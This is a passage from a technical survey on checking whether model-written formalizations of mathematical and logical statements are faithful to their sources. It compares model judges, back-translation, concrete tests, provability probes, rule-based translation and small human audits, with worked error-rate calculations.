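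A consistent judge can still produce a cycle between systems, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This would happen if there were three equally common kinds of source, on which the judge ranked the systems A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each of those wins would then hold on two-thirds of sources. A cycle among outputs for a single source, however, means that the judge isn't applying one consistent standard.

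*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often model judges produced cycles among three candidates. The average rate was 0.44 when the judges compared how engaging chat replies were. With six replies and one verdict per pair, at most 8 of the 20 trios can form a cycle, a rate of 0.40. The reported figure must therefore include pairs in which the judge preferred whichever reply came first. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also reports a strong correlation between order effects and intransitive choices, so reducing order effects should also reduce intransitive choices.

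### Comparing only some of the pairs

Judging every pair of 50 outputs in both orders takes 2,450 comparisons, many of which add little information because one output is obviously worse. *SABER-Math* (2026) describes a system that uses the Swiss format from chess tournaments. The system pairs outputs at random in the first round, then matches each with a new opponent that has a similar number of wins.

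*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that a tournament with selected pairs ranked 20 models almost as well as comparing every pair. In a simulation in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), dropping the lowest-ranked candidates partway through cut the number of model calls from 12,000 to 4,759, while the rank correlation with the true order fell only from 0.92 to 0.89.

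*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie and Fathullah, 2024) reports that, when there were many candidates, as few as 2% of the comparisons gave similar performance to using all of them. A small set can't be cut that far, because linking n outputs in one ranking takes at least n − 1 comparisons, or 2/n of all pairs. For ten outputs, that minimum is 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, and it leaves no spare comparisons to correct a mistaken verdict.

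### How preferences differ from equivalence tests

A judge can pick the better of two outputs when an equivalence test only shows that they differ, as with outputs 1 and 4 of the recurring decimal example. It can also compare outputs that don't type-check, which an equivalence checker can't do.

A judge can also break a tie between equivalence classes. An evaluator could take one output from each class and ask the judge which is more faithful. If one class used 0.66 and the other 2/3, a judge who noticed the truncation would choose the correct class in one comparison.

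However, a ranking does not mark the boundary between faithful and unfaithful outputs. If a judge saw only outputs 1 and 4, the winner would still be false. Bradley–Terry strengths don't mark the boundary either, because multiplying them all by ten leaves every prediction unchanged. *SABER-Math* makes a similar point about search results, where the same rank can mean a highly informative document for one query and the best of several weak ones for another.

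A judge's verdict also comes without a proof, unlike a successful equivalence test. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) had models translate competition problems from other proof assistants into Lean, then used a version of BEq to compare the translations with reference statements. Of the 322 translations that type-checked, the test proved 174 (54%) equivalent to the reference, and anyone can rerun those proofs. A judge could also give a preference for each of the other 148 pairs, but readers couldn't check it mechanically.

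### How people and models ranked formalizations

Zhang and colleagues had two people rank three formalizations of each of 100 statements, half from miniF2F and half from ProofNet. The experiment shows how consistent such rankings are.

| Benchmark | Same ranking of all three | Same verdict on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 38% | 70% |
| ProofNet | 22% | 68.67% |

The two people disagreed less than the low agreement on full rankings suggests, because one disputed pair is enough to change a ranking. On ProofNet, they gave the same ranking for 11 statements and agreed on 103 of 150 pairs, so at least 31 of the other 39 statements had only one disputed pair. Still, they disagreed on nearly a third of pairs, so one person's preference is weak evidence about which of two outputs is better.

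The model judges scored each version separately, and Zhang and colleagues derived rankings from the scores, so the order of the candidates couldn't affect the result. The rankings were closer to the human ones when the models answered separate questions about features such as quantifiers, constants and conciseness than when they gave a general verdict. With separate questions, GPT-4.1-mini matched the humans on miniF2F better than the larger GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.4 did, though it wasn't the best judge on ProofNet. Small differences between judges mean little, since even a judge that copied one person exactly would agree with the other person on only about 70% of pairs.

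Zhang and colleagues don't report where the expert-written reference ranked. The closest evidence comes from a separate sample, in which one expert rated references and GPT-4.1's outputs individually. That sample isn't representative because it contains only statements whose references GPT-4.1 had flagged as possibly wrong.

| Sample | Version | Preserves the source's logic | Type-checks | Average rating out of 5 |
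|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, Isabelle (50) | Reference | 24% | 100% | 4.06 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 52% | 4.00 |
| miniF2F, Lean (25) | Reference | 40% | 100% | 4.04 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 20% | 3.64 |
| ProofNet, Lean (25) | Reference | 68% | 100% | 4.48 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 40% | 12% | 3.56 |

On both miniF2F samples, the references got higher average ratings even though they preserved the source's logic much less often. The rating scale explains much of this. A score of 4 meant minor flaws that were easy to fix, and the expert also took type-checking into account. A reference that states a lower bound instead of a minimum is unfaithful, but a short addition would fix it. A judge asked which version is "better" may therefore choose the one that is easier to repair. An evaluator who cares about faithfulness should ask only about faithfulness, preferably after setting aside outputs that don't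 type-check.

Model judges could also favour outputs from related models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B score outputs from GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. Both judges put GPT-4.1 ahead, though their scores differed considerably. On Lean, GPT-4.1-mini scored GPT-4.1 at 0.891 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.703, while the Qwen judge scored them at 0.621 and 0.461. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of favouritism, but the test could easily miss a moderate bias because GPT-4.1 was so much stronger. Comparing two systems of similar quality would be a better test.

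### Weighting the judges on a panel

An evaluator can combine several judges, but giving them equal votes lets poor judges distort the ranking. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a parameter γ for each judge k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

A judge with a high γ reliably picks the system with the higher score, and one with a γ near zero chooses almost at random. In one panel of eight judges, the estimates ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. When two systems' scores differ by 1, the judge with the highest γ would prefer the higher-scoring system 97% of the time, and the judge with the lowest would prefer it 51% of the time. The program estimates the γ values and the systems' scores together from the judges' choices, without using any correct answers. As Xu and colleagues point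 out, γ therefore measures how sharply a judge separates systems along the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct.

For this panel of six weaker judges and two stronger ones, weighting the votes raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. But that reference came from applying the same weighted method to the full dataset, which favours the weighted result. A comparison with human preferences for chatbots is better evidence. There, weighting raised the correlation from 0.970 to 0.996, so equal votes already gave nearly the same ranking.

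Qian and colleagues use a similar model, but with the probabilities that each judge assigns to its choices instead of just the winners. This requires access to the model's internal scores, which closed models may not provide. On a set of news summaries, the average rank correlation with human scores was as follows:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the eight judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
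| Bradley–Terry with equal weights | 0.494 |
| Bradley–Terry with estimated weights | 0.505 |
| Best single judge, with Bradley–Terry | 0.504 |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a Bradley–Terry model at all, and the weighted panel was barely better than its best member. Weighting is still useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best. Judges with higher estimated reliability tended to agree more with people (correlation 0.72 across the eight judges), but estimated reliability correlated more strongly (0.90) with how rarely a judge produced cycles. The method therefore mainly gives weight to consistent judges, even if their judgments are wrong.

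For example, a judge might always prefer `2 / 3 * 6 = 4`, which is false in Lean, because it is the shortest version of the recurring decimal problem. If most of the panel did the same, their choices would fit a single ranking well and those judges would get high weights. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a consistently biased majority from a correct one without outside information. Xu and colleagues' model also assumes that judges err independently, which is doubtful given the measurements of shared errors.

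Cai and colleagues get that outside information from a few human comparisons. Ranking 20 systems from human choices alone means estimating 19 independent numbers. Their method first identifies the main patterns in the model judges' preferences, then uses the human choices to decide how much weight each pattern should get. With two patterns, it has to estimate only two numbers from the human choices, so it needs many fewer of them. If people care about something that none of the patterns captures, relying on the patterns introduces an error that more human data won't remove. The method therefore adjusts how much it relies on the model judges.

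None of these three groups used formalizations in their panels or their human comparisons. To apply Cai and colleagues' method to formalizations, an evaluator would need human judgements specifically about faithfulness. Otherwise, the calibration could favour statements that are easy to repair rather than faithful, as the expert's ratings did in Zhang and colleagues' sample.

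## Checks that can expose an error all outputs share

Finding an error that every output shares requires evidence from outside the outputs, such as the source text, examples with known answers or a person's reading. A check that uses such evidence can still miss the error if a model does the checking, because that model may misread the source just as the models that wrote the formalizations did.

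### Back-translation

Translating an output back into natural language can catch a truncated decimal, because "0.66 times 6 equals 4" doesn't match "0.6 recurring". But it can miss other errors. Lean rounds `2 / 3` down to 0, so `2 / 3 * 6 = 4` is false. A model translating it back would naturally make the same mistake as the formalizer, reading the Lean as ordinary notation and producing "two-thirds times six is four", which matches the source.

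In *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, Yousefzadeh and Cao report that the Herald translator's 97% score on miniF2F fell to 67% when they reviewed the translations by hand. Ospanov and colleagues, who found a similar gap, also varied how many outputs the formalizer could produce for each problem. On the test half of the original miniF2F, they got these results for Herald and a second formalizer, Kimina:

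| Formalizer | Outputs per problem | Accuracy by back-translation check | Accuracy by human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

The check was too strict with one output per problem and too lenient with 128. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the judging model is more likely to hallucinate when it has more outputs to assess. A simpler explanation may be that people reviewed only the first output that type-checked, whereas the automatic check apparently counted a problem as solved if any of its 128 outputs passed. If a judge's mistakes were independent and it wrongly accepted 3% of unfaithful outputs, it would accept at least one of 128 such outputs 98% of the time. An evaluator who uses back-translation to select from many outputs should therefore measure how often the selected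 output is faithful.

A "formal round trip" translates a formula into English and back into logic, then uses a solver to compare the two formulas. The check doesn't use the source text, so a wrong formula passes if the model translates it consistently in both directions. In the *FOL-Proof* experiments, one such check accepted 90.3% of correct formulas on a set of simple sentences but rejected only 22.0% of formulas with a planted error. On longer sentences, a majority vote of three small models rejected 98.8% of the wrong formulas but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones.

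### Judging one output against its source

A judge of single outputs reads the source and one formalization and returns a grade or a verdict. Unlike a preference judge, it can reject every candidate. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 227 statements that had no references, taken from four university textbooks. They accepted an output if it type-checked in Lean and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

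To validate this rule, three people reviewed 59 formalizations by Aristotle without seeing the models' grades. The rule matched the majority of reviewers on 54 of them (91.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.6% to 96.3%). That rate overstates how well the judges detect unfaithful formalizations. Six of the 59 outputs didn't type-check and needed no judge. The reviewers found six of the other 53 unfaithful, and the judges had accepted two of those six. The judges matched the reviewers on 48 of the 53, but a judge that accepted everything would have matched them on 47.

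The rule was more useful on outputs with more errors. For an agent built on GPT-5.2, a reviewer judged 67 of 70 accepted outputs faithful, and three reviewers found that 54 of the 67 rejected outputs were unfaithful. Applied to all the agent's outputs, these figures imply that the judges missed about 9% of the errors and rejected about 9% of the faithful outputs.

The second judge, Gemini, added little because it accepted 98.7% of the outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. Both models and people can miss a mistake, as they did with one of the agent's outputs. In the source, a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample to the Lean version. Gemini gave the output 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the three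 reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

Judges also become less informative as formalizers improve. If a share e of the outputs is unfaithful, and the judge wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful outputs and wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones, then

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a judge accepts 10% of unfaithful outputs and rejects 10% of faithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the outputs are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% of the outputs are unfaithful. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues saw this pattern when GPT-5.2 judged two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 outputs that type-checked, and a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed only 4 of these rejections to translation errors. Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own outputs, but there was separate evidence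 against the judge from Lean proofs that nine pairs of outputs were equivalent, even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two outputs in each pair differently. If those proofs derive each statement from the other instead of proving each on its own, GPT-5.2 must have misgraded at least one output in each pair.

A judge's error rates also vary between datasets. Xu, Quan and Freitas found that one judge missed 2.1% of unfaithful outputs on miniF2F and 72.1% on ProofNet. Its agreement with human labels on ProofNet was still 88.7%, because most of the outputs were faithful. These rates are imprecise because the human labels covered only 25 problems per dataset, but the difference between them is large enough to matter.

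### Concrete tests and mutants

A concrete test checks whether the formalization gives the right answer for a case where that answer is known. For the recurring decimal 0.666…, a test could check that three times the number equals 2. Every output that uses 0.66 fails this test, because 3 × 0.66 = 1.98. For a clinical trial open to adults, the tests could be patients aged 17, 18 and 19. A test doesn't require a complete reference, and people who can't read formal languages can often confirm the expected answer.

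Choosing cases that expose the error is difficult. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had GPT-5 write tests for requirements in the specification language Alloy. One requirement was that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5 produced a valid case, in which a student is enrolled, and an invalid one, in which a professor who isn't a student is enrolled. These tests catch a specification that merely requires every student to be enrolled in something, but not "No professor is enrolled in a course", the most common wrong answer among Cunha and Macedo's students.

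That answer is wrong because the model of the university lets one person be both a professor and a student. A test with such a person enrolled would expose the error, but anyone who assumes that professors can't be students is unlikely to think of it. If the model that writes the tests makes the same assumption as the formalizers, the tests will pass.

Mutants, which are deliberately altered copies of a program or specification, provide negative tests that a specification should reject. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them on specifications for 164 programming tasks. One task is to sort the elements of a list at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, leaving the rest in place. For the list 5, 1, 3, 2, the correct result is 2, 1, 3, 5. A specification that doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input would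 also accept 0, 1, 3, 0.

Yang and colleagues took an average of 756 correct input–output pairs per task from an existing test suite. They also altered the reference programs to obtain 10 wrong outputs per task. Using the proof assistant Rocq, a model then tried to prove that the specification accepted each case. Of the 164 specifications that Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote, 128 were well formed, 100 accepted the first correct case, and 46 accepted all the correct cases.

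The other 118 weren't necessarily wrong. With the same model as prover, only 50 of the 164 expert-written specifications passed all the correct cases, which means that many failures must reflect the difficulty of the proofs. The wrong outputs eliminated no further specifications from any of the six models tested. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass the correct cases are usually precise. But the prover attempted a proof for a wrong output only if it first judged that the specification would accept it, so a mistaken judgement could leave a weak specification undetected.

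Running a specification as a check on a program's behaviour avoids this dependence on proof. Wang and colleagues did this to find out why specifications had passed verification on faulty programs. They ran each program on up to 40 test inputs, prioritising those that triggered the fault. They classed a specification as too weak if it accepted too many of the wrong results without rejecting correct ones.

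Passing a mutant test shows that a specification detects changes to a program, but not that it is faithful to its source. If the list of facts shared by both models in Maji's first experiment had given the wrong age limit, a specification could have rejected every altered program and still enforced the wrong limit. The expected answers have to come from the source or from someone who understands it.

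### Known consequences

General theorems can't always be tested on individual cases, but they have consequences that a prover can check. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, developed a method called Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, which works as follows:

1. A language model reads the source and writes "probes", statements that the source should or should not imply.
2. A formalizer translates the probes into Lean, and the program discards those that don't type-check.
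3. A prover gets 30 seconds per query to test whether the formalization implies each probe, and whether the probe implies the formalization.
4. The program compares the results with those predicted from the source and calculates a score between 0 and 1.

To make the probes more specific, the program also alters the source mechanically, for example by dropping a hypothesis or swapping "for every" and "there is". The language model then looks for probes that distinguish the original from the altered version.

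On a benchmark with mechanically planted errors, the method detected 89.6% of unfaithful formalizations while wrongly flagging 3% of faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a model judge detected 63.3% and back-translation 58.9%. The method caught 94% of quantifier errors but only 66% of type errors, such as using the wrong kind of number. The benchmark favours the method because the probes target the same kinds of error that were planted. On 384 model-written formalizations, however, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement, compared with 0.81 between two experts and 0.58 for the judge.

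The method has a serious theoretical gap, because even a perfect prover could not use it to tell a faithful formalization from a wrong one when both are provable. One of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum, so that some x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. A wrong formalization says that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can equal y. Both statements are provable, so each implies the other and they have the same consequences. The method can separate them only if the prover can derive a probe from the faithful version within 30 seconds but cannot prove that probe from the library alone in the same time.

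The probes can also contain the same errors as the outputs, because models write, label and formalize the probes. If the formalizer misuses Lean's subtraction in both the output and the probes, the implications may still hold, and the check would then miss the error.

Mohammad and Sheikh describe one case that their probes missed, a formalization of "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" that uses monoids instead of groups. (A monoid is like a group, but its elements need not have inverses.) They treat the difference as a matter of convention, and a separate comparison of the types did flag it. But the monoid version is false, as a single concrete counterexample shows. The counterexample uses a monoid with elements 1, a and b in which any product of a's and b's equals a. The map that sends 1 to 1, and both a and b to 0, preserves multiplication and has a trivial kernel,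 but it isn't injective.

### Translation by fixed linguistic rules

The rule-based program in *FOL-Proof* derives up to 120 readings of a sentence and certifies a formula if a solver finds it equivalent to any of them. It rejects the formula only if it completes the search and finds no match among the readings it could translate. Otherwise it abstains, unless the formula is malformed.

The researchers tested the program on 3,000 translations that three small language models produced from long sentences. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's labels on 99.7% of them. Its acceptance rate for correct formulas and its rejection rate for wrong ones averaged 99.8%, compared with 63.9% for the best model-based check. The model-based checks also used small models, so the comparison doesn't show how well a current frontier model would do as a checker.

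All ten disagreements with the labels were false acceptances. In five of them, a sentence of the form "Some nurse is not trained" had become "No nurse is trained". The grammar permits this reading, although people almost never intend it. Because the program accepts any reading the grammar allows, it can approve an error that every language model makes, even though it learned nothing from their training data. The researchers also used a language model to help write the rules for each benchmark's vocabulary, which could introduce a shared error too.

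Abstention limits the method more than these errors do. On ProofWriter, a benchmark of logic questions, the program abstained on 22% of the correct reference formulas. When a solver answered only the questions in which every sentence had a certified translation, all its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions. When it used the first translation that ran, without any check, it answered 76.5% of the questions correctly. The program would probably abstain more often on ordinary mathematical prose than on these simple sentences.

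### Splitting faithfulness into separate checks

An overall verdict can hide what a judge failed to examine. Xu, Quan and Freitas divide the question into four:

- **Grounding:** does every symbol stand for something in the source or the library?
- **Statement:** does each formal statement say what its source sentence says?
- **Coverage:** does every claim in the source appear in the formalization?
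- **Inference:** does the conclusion follow from the premises and steps given?

In the recurring decimal example, 0.66 fails the statement check, and an output that leaves out the factor of 6 fails the coverage check. Xu, Quan and Freitas use a language model for these two checks and the proof assistant for four others, including checks of syntax and types. If an output fails a check, the formalizer revises it.

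Adding a check to such a loop doesn't always reduce the number of wrong outputs that pass. Let c and w be the shares of problems for which the existing checks pass a correct output and a wrong one. Suppose the new check wrongly rejects a share f of those correct outputs and wrongly accepts a share m of those wrong ones. Xu, Quan and Freitas prove that

m × w ≤ new share of wrong outputs that pass ≤ w + c × f

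For example, suppose the existing checks pass 70 correct and 12 wrong outputs on 100 problems, and the new check rejects 10% of the correct ones and misses 25% of the wrong ones. The new check then rejects 7 correct and 9 wrong outputs and passes the other 3 wrong ones. The loop continues on the 16 problems whose outputs were rejected, and it may eventually pass a wrong output for each. The final number of wrong outputs that pass is therefore between 3 and 19.

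If the system has no further attempts, it can't replace a rejected output, so the new check leaves exactly 3 wrong outputs and 63 correct ones. The danger comes from retrying until an output passes, as with the 128 attempts in the back-translation experiment. The proof also assumes that the new check doesn't change which candidates the formalizer produces, but in practice the check's feedback does change them.

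Xu, Quan and Freitas measured the effect of the statement check by removing it. They used ProofNet and e-SNLI, a collection of explanations for everyday inferences. Subtracting the wrong outputs from all those that passed gives the correct ones:

| Dataset | Statement check | Wrong outputs that passed | Correct outputs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet | Without | 15.2% | 72.9% |
| | With | 9.0% | 72.0% |
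| e-SNLI | Without | 28.0% | 56.7% |
| | With | 10.7% | 39.6% |

The check removed many wrong outputs and almost no correct ones on ProofNet, but on e-SNLI it removed about as many correct outputs as wrong ones. These figures depend mostly on the judge that missed 72.1% of unfaithful ProofNet outputs, so the true number of wrong outputs on ProofNet is probably higher.

False rejections can also damage good formalizations. On one e-SNLI problem, after negative feedback about inference, the formalizer added the premise that someone was human, which was not in the source. The statement check did not flag the addition. In a sample of 25 human-labelled e-SNLI problems, revision fixed four formalizations and spoiled two.

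The most useful check to add is one that catches what the existing checks miss. In these experiments, the coverage check missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the statement check had missed, so using both gave much less protection than their separate descriptions suggest. A check meant to find shared errors should be tested on wrong outputs that agree with one another, because its error rate on outputs in general may be much lower than its error rate on these.

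### Designing a small human audit

Somebody has to measure the error rates of every automatic check, even when there is a complete proof. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes whole research papers. Four experts reviewed its output for 20 papers after it had proved every item, and they found 21 unfaithful statements across seven of the papers.

Reviewing everything is expensive, but a small random sample can estimate how often agreement is misleading. Suppose systems A and B have each formalized 1,000 sources, and their outputs agree on 700. The evaluator can audit A as follows:

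1. Divide the sources into those on which the outputs agree and those on which they disagree or the comparison failed.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, mix the samples together and hide which group each item came from.
3. Show reviewers the source and A's output, without any automatic verdict, and ask whether the output is faithful.
4. Calculate the error rate in each group, then weight it by the group's size.

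Suppose the reviewers examine 150 outputs:

| Group | Sources | Audited | Unfaithful | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 700 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| A and B disagree or comparison failed | 300 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

An estimated 700 × 0.08 + 300 × 0.60 = 236 outputs are unfaithful, so A's accuracy is about 76.4%. The 70% agreement rate would have underestimated it. Treating the 150 audited outputs as one sample would give 74.7%, because disagreements are overrepresented among them.

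The standard error of the weighted estimate is

√(0.7² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 100 + 0.3² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.028

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 82% for A's accuracy. For the error rate among agreements, the Wilson interval, which works better for small percentages, is 4.1% to 15.0%. About 29 to 105 of the 700 agreements could therefore be shared errors.

Even if the reviewers had found no errors in the 100 agreements, the error rate among all 700 could still be as high as 3%, or 21 agreements, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need to check about 300 agreements and find no errors. An evaluator who audits only the disagreements can't estimate this rate.

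Auditing disagreements is enough, however, to decide which system is better. Two equivalent outputs are either both right or both wrong, so they don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the reviewers also examine B's outputs for the 50 audited disagreements and find 35 unfaithful, compared with 30 for A. A then leads by about 3 percentage points in overall accuracy, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so the audit doesn't settle the ranking. Auditing more disagreements would narrow that margin.

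The same weighting works with a judge's verdicts instead of agreement. In the study by Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, the judges accepted 131 of the GPT-5.2 agent's 227 formalizations, or 57.7%. The reviewers' results imply that about 125 of these were faithful, and the reviewers found another 13 faithful outputs among the 67 that the judges rejected. This raises the estimated accuracy to about 61%. Uncertainty about the accepted outputs gives a range of 57% to 63%.

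These calculations assume the reviewers are correct, but in *Beyond Compilation*, pairs of reviewers disagreed on roughly 9% to 24% of the Aristotle outputs. Reviewers' mistakes distort the estimated error rate most when real errors are rare, as they should be when outputs agree. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of faithful outputs and miss 10% of unfaithful ones, an observed error rate of 8% corresponds to a true rate of (0.08 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 3.5%. More than half of the apparent shared errors would then be false alarms.

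A second reviewer should check every output that the first one flags and a sample of those that passed. It also helps to ask reviewers for concrete reasons. If one says that the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses, the others can verify this, including the reviewer who gave the formalization 10 out of 10.
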